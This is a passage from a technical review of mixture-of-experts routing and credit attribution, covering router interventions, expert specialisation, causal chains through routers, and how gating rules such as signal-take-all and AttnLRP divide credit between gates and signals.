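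Most mixture-of-experts models also use load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. This may lead the router to use neglected experts more often, but load balancing depends on how many tokens each expert receives, not on how well that expert would have predicted a particular token.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the router could do better by retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They used about 2,000 correct solutions per model. Whenever the model gave the next token a probability below about 90 per cent, they sampled up to 32 other routes. If the best of these beat the current route, they raised the scores of the experts only in the better route and lowered the scores of those only in the current one.

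They then generated 160 answers to each of 90 competition problems and estimated the chance that at least one of K answers would be correct. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K, and at some values the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. These intervals account for randomness in the answers but not for the choice of problems, so they don't show how well the gains would carry over to other problems. Yoon and colleagues treat the result as evidence that some improvement is possible, not that their method is a good way to improve a model.

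Retraining the router raised the average probability of the next token only from about 89.6 to about 89.8 per cent on solutions written with the original router, weighting the three groups of tokens by size. Always picking the best sampled route with hindsight would have raised it to about 93.6 per cent. Retraining therefore achieved little of the apparent possible improvement, at least with this method and a router this simple.

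*Routing by Analogy* (2026) also found that changing routes helps most when the model is uncertain. Its method chooses experts for OLMoE partly by looking up similar cases. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 6.15 points in the third of questions where the model was most uncertain and by 2.99 points in the middle third, but fell by 1.52 points in the third where it was most confident. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues, but the changes look like gains of only four and two questions and a loss of one, in groups of about 66, which is too few to be convincing on its own.

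### Routers that never learned

Another way to test whether routes matter is to train a model whose router learns nothing. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi did this in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (2024), using small models based on GPT-2 that ran two of four experts per token. They froze the router at its random starting values in some models and gave it new random values at every training step in others. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

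| Router | Multilingual Wikipedia | English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Frozen at random values | 9.810 | 22.687 |
| New random values at every step | 11.752 | 26.879 |
| No router, one ordinary feed-forward block | 11.815 | 26.195 |

The frozen router did about as well as the learned one, differing by at most 0.01 nats. Fan and colleagues trained each model only once, so we can't conclude that the frozen router was better on Wikipedia. Constantly changing the router made results about 0.17 nats worse on both datasets. This left the mixture of experts roughly as good as a single ordinary block, even though it ran two experts for each token.

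A frozen router sends similar vectors to the same experts throughout training, so the experts can learn to process the tokens they get. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model's token vectors also adapt to the router. Neither kind of adaptation works if the assignment keeps changing, so we can't conclude from the frozen router that routes don't matter.

Suppose a frozen router happens to send maths to expert A and poetry to expert B. After training, each expert has a loss of 1.0 on its own kind of text and 3.0 on the other. If the router had sent maths to B and poetry to A from the start, the experts would have swapped roles and the losses would still be 1.0, so the initial assignment made no difference to how good the finished model was. But overriding the router after training to send a maths token to B raises the loss by 2.0.

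A delivery company could likewise assign its drivers' rounds at random. Any other assignment would have worked equally well at the start, but after a year each driver knows one set of streets, and exchanging rounds would slow everyone down. The frozen-router experiment compares assignments made before training, whereas the question here is about switching the route for a particular token in a trained model, as in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues.

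In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) also found small differences between routers. They trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Five designs that route by the angle between a token's vector and a learned vector for each expert reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72 over 15 runs. Freezing the experts' vectors at random values gave 35.03, and a fixed rule based on position gave 36.04. An ordinary learned router did best, at 32.76.

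The frozen version is therefore about 0.07 nats worse than the ordinary router. But an ordinary model without experts, using the same computation per token, did better than the frozen version, reaching 34.49. The mixture adds little with such tiny experts, so this experiment could show only small differences between routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak also trained the frozen and position-based versions only once each.

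### Geometry or expertise

Experts may adapt to the tokens they get, but researchers disagree about what those tokens have in common. Some think routers divide text by subject, as the word "expert" suggests, while others think they divide it only by the similarity of the models' internal vectors.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *MoE Routing Testbed* that dividing tokens by domain is useful. They trained small models with one mixture-of-experts layer on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, and built a reference router that gave each language its own four experts. Applying this rule only to the half of the tokens easiest to assign to a language gave a lower loss than any learned router they tested. Applying it to all tokens gave the worst result, probably because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language.

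Among the learned routers, those that divided tokens more cleanly by language while still using all the experts also tended to have a lower loss. But languages with different scripts are unusually easy to separate, so the result doesn't show that experts in an ordinary model specialise in subjects such as law or biology.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that specialisation reflects how close tokens' vectors are to each other. A router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so if two vectors are close together, their router scores must be close too. They prove a version of this that mainly considers the directions in which the vectors vary most, and they check it in five models. Experts therefore seem to specialise in a domain when texts from that domain have similar vectors.

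They describe similarity between vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar use of experts. But in their own results, tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar router scores, so similarity isn't necessary. It also isn't strictly sufficient for a single token, because two nearby vectors can lie on opposite sides of the boundary where two experts' scores are equal, and so go to different experts.

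The theory is compatible with the results of Falke and colleagues, since texts in different scripts presumably have different vectors. The disagreement is about whether the groups correspond to anything people would recognise as expertise. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 models, and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, about the same as solutions to different problems written by one model.

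The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect the route at least as much as the problem does, so a model can process the same mathematical content with quite different experts. This doesn't mean those experts are interchangeable, because the wording changed along with the route. An expert may be important for a token even if nobody can name the expert's specialty.

Wang and colleagues also removed experts from GPT-OSS-20B. In each of the last two layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts alone, but substantially when they added the answers, so some of the removed experts mattered when the model had to produce an answer. Engmann and colleagues measured OLMoE's redundancy only on Wikipedia text, and the model may depend more on particular experts when it generates text.

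## When an earlier component acts by changing the route, which one gets the credit?

A router chooses experts using scores it computes from the token's vector, and every earlier attention and feed-forward block has added something to that vector. An attention head can therefore affect the answer by changing which experts run in a later layer.

The router multiplies the vector by a matrix, so you can easily calculate how much an earlier component adds to each score, apart from the effect of the normalisation that most models apply first. If a head adds v to the vector, it adds v · w_A to expert A's score, where w_A is A's column of the router's matrix.

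Suppose a head in the two-expert example adds 1.0 to A's score and nothing to B's. A then scores 2.0 and B scores 1.5, so the router picks A. Without the head, A would score 1.0 and the router would pick B.

| Intervention | Expert that contributes | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 3.0 |
| Remove the head | B | 3.0 |
| Keep the head, delete A's output | neither | 1.0 |

The head determines the route, and A's output adds 2.0 to the answer score, but removing the head doesn't change the score. The head plays the same role as the engineer in the railway case, and philosophers disagree about whether she caused the train's arrival.

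### Why the effect may not carry through

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Even if one neuron strongly affects a second and the second strongly affects the output, the first may have almost no effect on the output.

Mueller takes two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. The earlier component must be able to produce every possible value of the middle one, and every path from it to the result must pass through the middle one. Neither condition is likely to hold for individual neurons. Many neurons feed into the middle one, so no single neuron can set its value, and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers. The main exception is a bottleneck, such as the whole vector at the end of a layer, which is much harder to interpret than a single head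 or feature.

A router is a bottleneck only for the choice of experts. An earlier component can change which experts run in a layer only by changing that layer's router scores. But it can affect the answer without changing those scores, because later attention heads and the experts themselves also use its output.

In the example, the chain fails even though the head has no other effects. If the middle link is "A ran", the head has a path to the score that bypasses it, because removing the head makes B run. If the middle link is "which expert ran", no path bypasses it, but the score does not depend on which expert ran.

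Halpern's pair of conditions is sufficient but not necessary, so a chain that fails them may still transmit the effect. Mueller also doesn't measure how often chains fail in trained models. But we have a specific reason to expect failures at a router. Elsewhere in a network, the effect of a small change passed through one middle component is roughly the product of the two links, and it disappears only if another path cancels it. A router that always picks the same number of experts has some cancellation built in, because anything that brings one expert in pushes another out. The head's effect through the selection is therefore the difference between what the two experts contribute, and A's contribution alone tells us little about it.

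### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller's other concern is redundancy. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an effect on its own, a search that removes one component at a time will miss both. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

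Contributions to a router's scores add up too, but the selection depends only on which scores are highest. Suppose two heads each add 1.0 to A's score, and B would lead by 0.5 without them:

| Heads present | A's lead over B | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | A |
| Either one alone | 0.5 | A |
| Neither | −0.5 | B |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the router's selection, although the two heads together determine it. If the router also weights the experts, removing one head will shift the gate weights slightly, so an experimenter might still notice an effect. Routers therefore seem a likely place to find redundant causes.

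Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller recommends adding a component's activity as well as removing it. Adding activity would reveal both heads, because adding either one to a run with neither makes the router pick A. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model, so he suggests building up sets of components step by step.

He writes that when a head has a backup, simple ablation would find the original head, and would find the backup only after the original is gone. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates completely, ablating the original doesn't change the output and the search finds neither head.

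### How much of the chain to keep

Researchers often summarise how a model performs a task as a circuit, a small set of components and the connections between them. Many methods keep a component only if removing it changes the output. In the example with one head, this rule would keep expert A and drop the head, so the circuit would not explain why A ran.

Mueller encountered a similar gap in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study he co-authored had identified a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a list, but the circuit did not show how the model computed that feature. He therefore repeated the search with the feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output. He found features that detect particular numbers, later ones that detect sequences of numbers, and still later ones that detect increasing sequences.

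However, the search also found features for a particular citation format, which may only reflect the texts Mueller used. Keeping every such local cause would make the circuit too large to understand. He recommends keeping some of them, prioritizing those that most simplify the explanation, and using varied texts to filter out the rest. He thinks the components that directly affect the output may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune the model.

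This is one example with features he labelled by hand, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show where to set the cutoff. Dropping a component based on a few prompts is also risky with routers. If B added only 0.5 on another prompt, the same head would be worth 1.5 there.

### What makes a router select an expert

*RouterInterp* tries to explain the selection itself. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

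The method measures how close an expert is to the boundary of selection. For expert A, the margin is

m_A = s_A − τ_A

where s_A is A's router score and τ_A is the K-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects A when the margin is positive. The method then uses a gradient to estimate how much each feature contributes to the margin:

c = z · (d · ∇m_A)

z is the strength of the feature on this token, d is its direction in the vector, and ∇m_A is the gradient of the margin. If z is 3.0 and each unit of the feature raises the margin by 0.3, removing the feature would lower the margin by about 0.9, so an expert with a margin of 0.5 would no longer be selected.

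Gradients work better for the margin than for the answer score, because the margin does not jump when one expert replaces another. Using the margin also credits both heads in the redundancy example, since each adds 1.0 to it. *RouterInterp* acknowledges that the gradient estimate can still be wrong if removing a feature changes which other expert sets the threshold.

For each expert, the researchers chose 45 features that supported its selection more on tokens it received than on other tokens. One language model described the expert from examples of these features, and another used that description to predict whether the router would select the expert in new passages. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that the model predicted.

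| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting "selected" would score 0.26, so the descriptions are informative but far from complete. Some also describe odd combinations. One expert, for example, responds both to programming directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs.

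None of this shows that the features affect the answer. A feature for spices might lead the router to select one expert when the next-ranked expert would have done just as well. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, using other routes hardly changed the prediction on confident tokens, so a feature could determine the route for those tokens and still have almost no effect on the prediction through that route. To find out, one would have to remove the feature, let the router select again and measure how the answer changes.

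### From a head to an answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tried to test the whole chain. They gave Qwen1.5-MoE factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and measured the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer. Each prompt scores 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the measure averages these scores.

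They first found correlations of up to 0.68 between the activity of certain attention heads and certain experts. They then intervened in two ways:

- **Suppressing a head:** When they suppressed head 12 in layer 19, the average gating probability of the top four experts fell by 54 per cent, and the mean reciprocal rank fell by 29 per cent.
- **Forcing an expert:** When they forced expert 59 in layer 20 to run whatever the router's scores, the model recovered 85 per cent of its original mean reciprocal rank.

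Li and colleagues conclude that attention heads guide the selection of experts. The suppression result is good evidence that this head affects the router. But suppressing the head both changed the routing and made the answers worse, which doesn't show that the first change caused the second. The head may also carry information about Canada that the experts need, in which case the answers would get worse even if the same experts ran with the same weights.

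The 85 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not say whether the head was still suppressed when they forced the expert. The word "recovered" suggests that it was. If so, forcing the expert raised the score from 71 to 85 per cent of its original value, recovering only about half of the loss.

Even a full recovery would not show that the head had acted through expert 59. An expert that promotes place names might improve the answers even if something else had made them worse.

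Other results in the same paper suggest that losing expert 59 does not explain most of the damage. It was the most important routed expert for birthplaces and capital cities, yet blocking it lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.85 to 0.84 for birthplaces and from 0.71 to 0.68 for capital cities. Running one routed expert alongside the shared expert, instead of the usual four, lowered the overall figure from 0.63 to 0.59, a loss of about 6 per cent, compared with 29 per cent from suppressing one head. The comparison is rough because these figures may come from different sets of prompts, but it suggests that suppressing the head either made the router select experts that worsened the answers or damaged the answers in some way that had little to do with routing.

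A better test would hold the route fixed. One could record the experts and gate weights from the normal run and from the run with the head suppressed, and then combine them as follows:

| Experiment | If the head acts only through the route | If the head acts only in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the head and let the routers respond | answers get worse | answers get worse |
| Suppress the head but keep the normal route and weights | no change | answers get worse |
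| Keep the head but impose the route and weights from the suppressed run | answers get worse | no change |

Li and colleagues report only the experiment in the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. A real head probably acts in both ways, so the effects in the other two rows may not add up to the total, as Gu found when separating the effects of routing from those of rounding errors.

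Suppressing other heads in layer 19 would also help, since disabling almost any head might disturb the router. So would forcing experts other than 59. One could also repeat the middle experiment with only the selection held fixed. In the formula that Li and colleagues give, the model applies the softmax before selecting experts and does not rescale the weights, so a fall of 54 per cent in the gating probability could weaken the routed experts without changing which ones run.

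They also used Integrated Gradients to trace the experts' activity back to particular heads, which accounted for 28 per cent of it on average. But their example traces an expert in layer 21 back to a head in layer 22. Layer 21 runs first, so the head cannot have influenced that expert's selection on the same token, and the labels may be wrong.

### Intervening on the route itself

Researchers can also change the routing directly, without altering the earlier components. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports such experiments on small models that Ternovtsii and Bilak trained. Their router measures the angle between each token's position and each expert's. To steer a token towards an expert, they shift the token's position in that expert's direction. They can also block an expert so that the router selects another.

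| Intervention | Probability of time words | Probability of place words |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards a matching expert (median) | +321% | +56% |
| Block a matching expert | −33.7% | −23.2% |
| Block a random expert | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The steering tests used 44 prompts for time and 39 for place, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". The probability of time words rose on 43 of the 44 time prompts. This shows that changing the route can strongly affect what the model predicts.

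The comparison with random experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random expert would usually not have been running anyway. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token. Blocking another selected expert would be a fairer control.

Steering and blocking can also give quite different impressions of an expert's importance, because steering shows what the expert can do if the router selects it, while blocking shows whether the model was relying on it. Steering towards an expert for number words raised the probability of those words by 63 per cent, but blocking an expert of this kind had no measurable effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

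In another experiment, the researchers left the routing unchanged and rewrote the vector that an expert adds. Changing the output of an expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. This is more direct evidence about the expert's own contribution, because no other expert replaces it in that layer. When the researchers knocked out single experts, knockouts in layers 0 and 6 had the largest average effects on the model's predictions.

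Steering a token towards one expert changes its distance from every expert in the layer, so the effects cannot be credited to the target expert alone. In one test, steering only towards time raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent. When the researchers also steered towards place in the same layer, the increase fell to 41 per cent. When they instead added steering towards number words in a later layer, it was 513 per cent. They attribute the interference to the shift in all the layer's scores, not to overlap between the experts.

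They also steered a model with a linear router by adding a constant to one expert's score. The probability of place words rose by up to 293 per cent, compared with 107 per cent for time words in the corresponding test of the geometric router. Because the words differ, we can't tell from these numbers which router is easier to steer, but the effects are clearly not unique to geometric routing. The advantage of geometric routing is that one can find a suitable expert from its position, whereas with the linear router the researchers had to run prompts to see which experts responded. It is not clear how far the results apply to larger models with more complex experts.

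Hu, Li and colleagues (*What Gets Activated*, 2026) changed router scores in larger models and measured how far the models' predictions moved. They call experts with a large effect "driver experts". Changing one expert's score also affects the other experts, so this measure credits a single expert with an effect of the whole mixture. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy for the expert's causal effect.

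Multiplying the scores of driver experts by 0.8 reduced accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8 to 51.5 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE and from 51.4 to 44.1 per cent in Mixtral. Multiplying by a factor such as 1.2 improved accuracy. These experiments show that the routing matters to the task, but multiplication is an awkward way to test it, because multiplying a negative score by 1.2 makes the router less likely to select that expert.

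### Routing other languages like English

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* begins by reporting that models tend to perform better in languages whose tokens they route similarly to English in the middle layers. This correlation doesn't show that the routing improves the answers, because a model that understands a language well may produce vectors similar to those for English, which would lead to both similar routes and better answers.

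To test this, the researchers identified experts that the routers selected much more often for English maths or medical text than for general text. While the model answered questions in other languages, they either added half a standard deviation to those experts' scores in the middle layers or forced the routers there to select them. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in languages other than English.

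| Model | Maths, normal | Maths, steered | Medicine, normal | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |

The averages rose in all six cases, which is fairly good evidence that the routing has some effect of its own. But the gains were small, and the researchers tuned the choice of experts and the strength of the intervention for each model. Results also varied a lot between languages. On the maths questions, GPT-OSS improved from 52.4 to 62.0 per cent in Swahili, while Qwen3 fell from 84.8 to 80.4 per cent in Thai. Each language had only 250 questions, so the drop in Thai amounts to 11 answers. English maths scores fell slightly in all three models.

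Deactivating experts never improved the results, and neither did steering outside the middle layers. Steering layers only slightly outside the chosen range made performance significantly worse. This suggests that routing languages differently is useful in the early and late layers, so a route closer to the English one is not always better.

Qwen3 scores 95.2 per cent on maths in English, 18.8 points higher than in other languages, and steering closed only about 8 per cent of that gap. One might expect a larger improvement if unsuitable routing were the main cause. However, the researchers steered only 22 experts across 28 layers, and the routers still determined most of the route, so a better choice of experts might close more of the gap.

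## How is credit divided when a gate scales a signal instead of selecting it?

Raising an expert's router score often changes only the weight the layer gives that expert, because it was already running. Many gates only scale signals and never select among them. Scaling causes no sudden change of expert, but it is still hard to divide credit for the product between the gate value and the signal it multiplies.

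### Gates that multiply

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the equations of an LSTM, which with c as the memory and the usual tanh function are:

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t−1} + b_i)

z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t−1} + b_z)

c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}

y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, y_{t−1} is the previous output, and the W, U and b terms are learned. The input gate i_t scales the new content z_t, the forget gate f_t scales the old memory, and the output gate o_t scales what the network reads out. The formulas for f_t and o_t have the same form as the one for i_t.

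A gated linear unit computes (W_up x) ⊙ Act(W_gate x), as Mixtral's experts do internally. An attention head computes

o_j = Σᵢ A_ji v_i, where A_ji = softmax over i of (q_j · k_i / √d)

The query q_j comes from the token that is receiving information, the key k_i and the value v_i come from a token that may supply it, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. All of these have the form output = gate × signal:

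| Component | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, writing to memory | i_t | z_t |
| LSTM, keeping memory | f_t | c_{t−1} |
| Gated linear unit | Act(W_gate x) | W_up x |
| Attention head, for one earlier token | A_ji | v_i |
| Mixture of experts with fixed routing | gate weight | E_i(x) |

In a gated linear unit, the choice of which factor to call the gate is partly a convention. The model computes both factors from the same vector, and in many language models the "gate" can be negative or larger than 1. A credit rule that treats gates and signals differently therefore needs a reason for calling one factor the gate and the other the signal.

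### Dividing a product

Suppose a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its signal rises from 1.0 to 3.0. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, an increase of 2.2, which has three parts:

- 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 from the change in the gate, with the old signal
- 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 from the change in the signal, with the old gate
- 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 from the two changes together

The third part, the interaction, is more than half of the total here. The same three parts appear when a rectangle grows in both width and height. One strip of the new area is due to the added width and another to the added height, but the corner between them exists only because both increased.

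Methods of assigning credit differ mainly in what they do with the corner:

| Method | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the gate first | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Change the gate last | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Shapley value | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Attribution patching from the starting point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input at the end point | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Equal split of the final output | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
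| Signal-take-all | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first four methods are meant to explain the increase of 2.2. The last three apply to the final output of 2.4, so they implicitly compare it with an output of zero.

Changing the gate first gives the rescue from patching the gate alone into the original state, while changing it last gives what the output would lose if only the gate went back to its old value. As with route and content, both measurements are correct, and the product doesn't determine which order to use.

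The Shapley value averages the credits from the two orders, which splits the interaction equally. The credits add up to the total and don't depend on which factor we call the gate. Integrated Gradients gives the same credits on a straight path between the two states. The gate changes by 0.6 while the signal averages 2.0, so the gate gets 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. The equal split is still a convention, and the credits depend on the starting point. If both factors started at zero instead, each would get 1.2. The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors, since 20 factors have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

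Attribution patching from the starting point leaves out the interaction. From the end point, it would count the interaction twice, giving 1.8 and 1.6. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction would give the exact joint change of 2.2 in one step, because a product of two factors has no terms above second order. It still wouldn't determine how to divide the interaction of 1.2 between the gate and the signal.

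Gradient times input multiplies each factor by the slope of the output with respect to it. The slope for each factor is the other factor, so the gate and the signal each get 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4. The output would fall by exactly this much if we set either factor to zero. Each figure therefore correctly shows that the output needed that factor, but the two can't be shares of one output because they add up to 4.8, twice the output.

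The example assumes that the gate can change on its own. An attention head's weights add to 1, so raising one token's weight by 0.6 takes a total of 0.6 away from the other tokens. If those tokens have the same value vector as the first, the head's output doesn't change.

### Giving the signal everything

The signal-take-all rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. At each unit, the method divides the credit among the unit's inputs, keeping the total roughly constant. This is easy for a sum, because each term can get credit in proportion to its size. If a unit adds 3 and 1, the inputs get three quarters and one quarter of its credit.

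Products have no such natural shares, and researchers tried several rules. Arras and colleagues compared four of them in LSTMs. If R is the credit for the product, z_g is the number that enters the gate's sigmoid and z_s is the number that enters the signal's tanh, the rules are:

| Rule | Credit for the gate | Credit for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R |
| Equal | R / 2 | R / 2 |
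| Proportional | R · z_g / (z_g + z_s) | R · z_s / (z_g + z_s) |
| Absolute | R · \|z_g\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | R · \|z_s\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) |

The proportional and absolute rules would give a sigmoid gate no credit when its input is zero, even though the gate halves the signal at that point.

The usual argument for signal-take-all is that the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. To explain an output, they find the nearest point where it would be zero and assign credit according to the distance from that point. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is. The nearest such point therefore has the same gate value, and the signal gets all the credit. The argument is exact if the signal passes through unchanged,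 but only approximate if it passes through a tanh.

This argument depends heavily on the choice of reference point. A gate can remove nearly all of the output by falling from 0.8 to 0.001, without reaching zero. The reference point doesn't have to be a state the network would have been in if the gate's input had been different.

The rule did well in tests, though. In one, Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs, each with one memory cell, to add two numbers from a longer sequence. A good method should give those two numbers credit in proportion to their values and give the rest none.

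| Rule | Correlation with the first number | Correlation with the second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Absolute | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |

They also tested the rules on a larger LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted up to five words from each sentence in order of credit and measured how the model's accuracy changed. Signal-take-all found influential words about as well as deleting each word in turn to measure its effect, while the other three rules were hardly better than chance. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) had already adopted signal-take-all, citing evidence that relevance propagation works poorly in LSTMs when gates take part.

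However, the addition test can't show that gates deserve no credit. In the usual version of the task, separate markers indicate which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear how much credit a marker should get. This is very similar to asking how much credit a gate should get, so the test measures only whether a method finds the content. Signal-take-all also did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suggest that such networks may store some of the numbers in their gates.

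The signal-take-all rule clearly fails in a third experiment. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but the coins only count once it has picked up a moneybag, and the whole reward comes at the end. An LSTM that learned to predict the reward stored whether the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave credit to the coins and none to the moneybag, while the equal and proportional rules gave some to both.

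If the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins, each worth 1, the reward is 3. Without the moneybag it would be 0, so the moneybag passes the but-for test, unlike the railway switch. The Shapley value splits each coin's reward equally between that coin and the moneybag, which gives the moneybag 1.5 and each coin 0.5. Signal-take-all gives the moneybag 0 and each coin 1. That is a bad explanation of why there was any reward, though it would be reasonable if we already knew the agent had the moneybag and wanted to know which coins it collected.

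### Splitting the credit equally

The same disagreement reappeared with transformers. Some researchers treated attention weights as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all because all the credit then goes to the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the credit equally between the attention weights and the values. It passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax using gradient times input, then splits what remains equally between queries and keys. The attention pattern and the tokens that influenced it can therefore get credit. Later work, including *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), still uses these rules.

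For two factors, an equal split is the Shapley value with a starting point of zero, because neither factor produces anything without the other. But the agreement breaks down when there are more factors. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, repeated equal splitting depends on the order in which the computer multiplies. Their example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

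| How the network computes it | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both versions give the same output for every input, and setting any factor to zero removes the full 24. The Shapley value with a starting point of zero would give each factor 8, however the factors are grouped.

The order of multiplication also matters in a mixture-of-experts layer, because an expert's contribution is its gate weight times the product inside a gated linear unit. If the program multiplies by the gate weight last, equal splitting gives the router's gate weight half of the credit and each inner factor a quarter. If the program instead multiplies W_up x by the gate weight before combining it with the inner gate, the layer's output is the same, but the router's share falls to a quarter. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes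 a way to propagate relevance through the software's record of each operation. This makes the method easier to apply to new models, but any equal splits would still follow the grouping in the code.

To test the problem in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention models without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders. The two models' credits for the same images had a correlation of 0.79. A method that depended only on the function would give a correlation of 1. The credits' correlations with the effects of removing single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07, so in this case neither model's credits were useful for predicting those effects.

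Results on real transformers are mixed. You et al. compared credits in BERT, an older language model, with the effect of removing each word. On short film reviews, treating attention weights as constant gave an average correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule is at fault, partly because softmax gives every token some attention even when none stands out, and AttnLRP can treat this default attention as evidence.

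*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a different test. Each model chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good method should give the most credit to the verb's subject. The table gives the subject's mean reciprocal rank, so higher is better.

| Model | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random credits |
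|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| GPT2-small | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP did better in BERT and Llama, but treating attention weights as constant did better in GPT-2. In 2025, Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. The test also can't directly show which rule divides a product correctly. The subject might matter because of the information it carries or because it attracts attention, and both rules could rank it first.

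There may be no general answer to how much credit the gate deserves. But signal-take-all should do badly whenever the important information acts by changing the gate, as the moneybag does. The BERT evidence also shows that including the gate can make a method less accurate if the rule for passing credit to the next step back is poor.

### Why a head attends to one token and not another

Treating attention patterns as fixed is also common in work on circuits. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence later features and the model's answer. In their original graphs, they froze the attention patterns from the run, because a head with fixed attention weights is linear and its effects are easy to trace.

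Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that for many prompts the frozen attention patterns hide the most important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but not very informative, because the hard part was finding the right word to copy.

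Their solution is to explain the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is the product of a vector from the query side and a vector from the key side. If each vector is a sum of features, one can multiply out the brackets:

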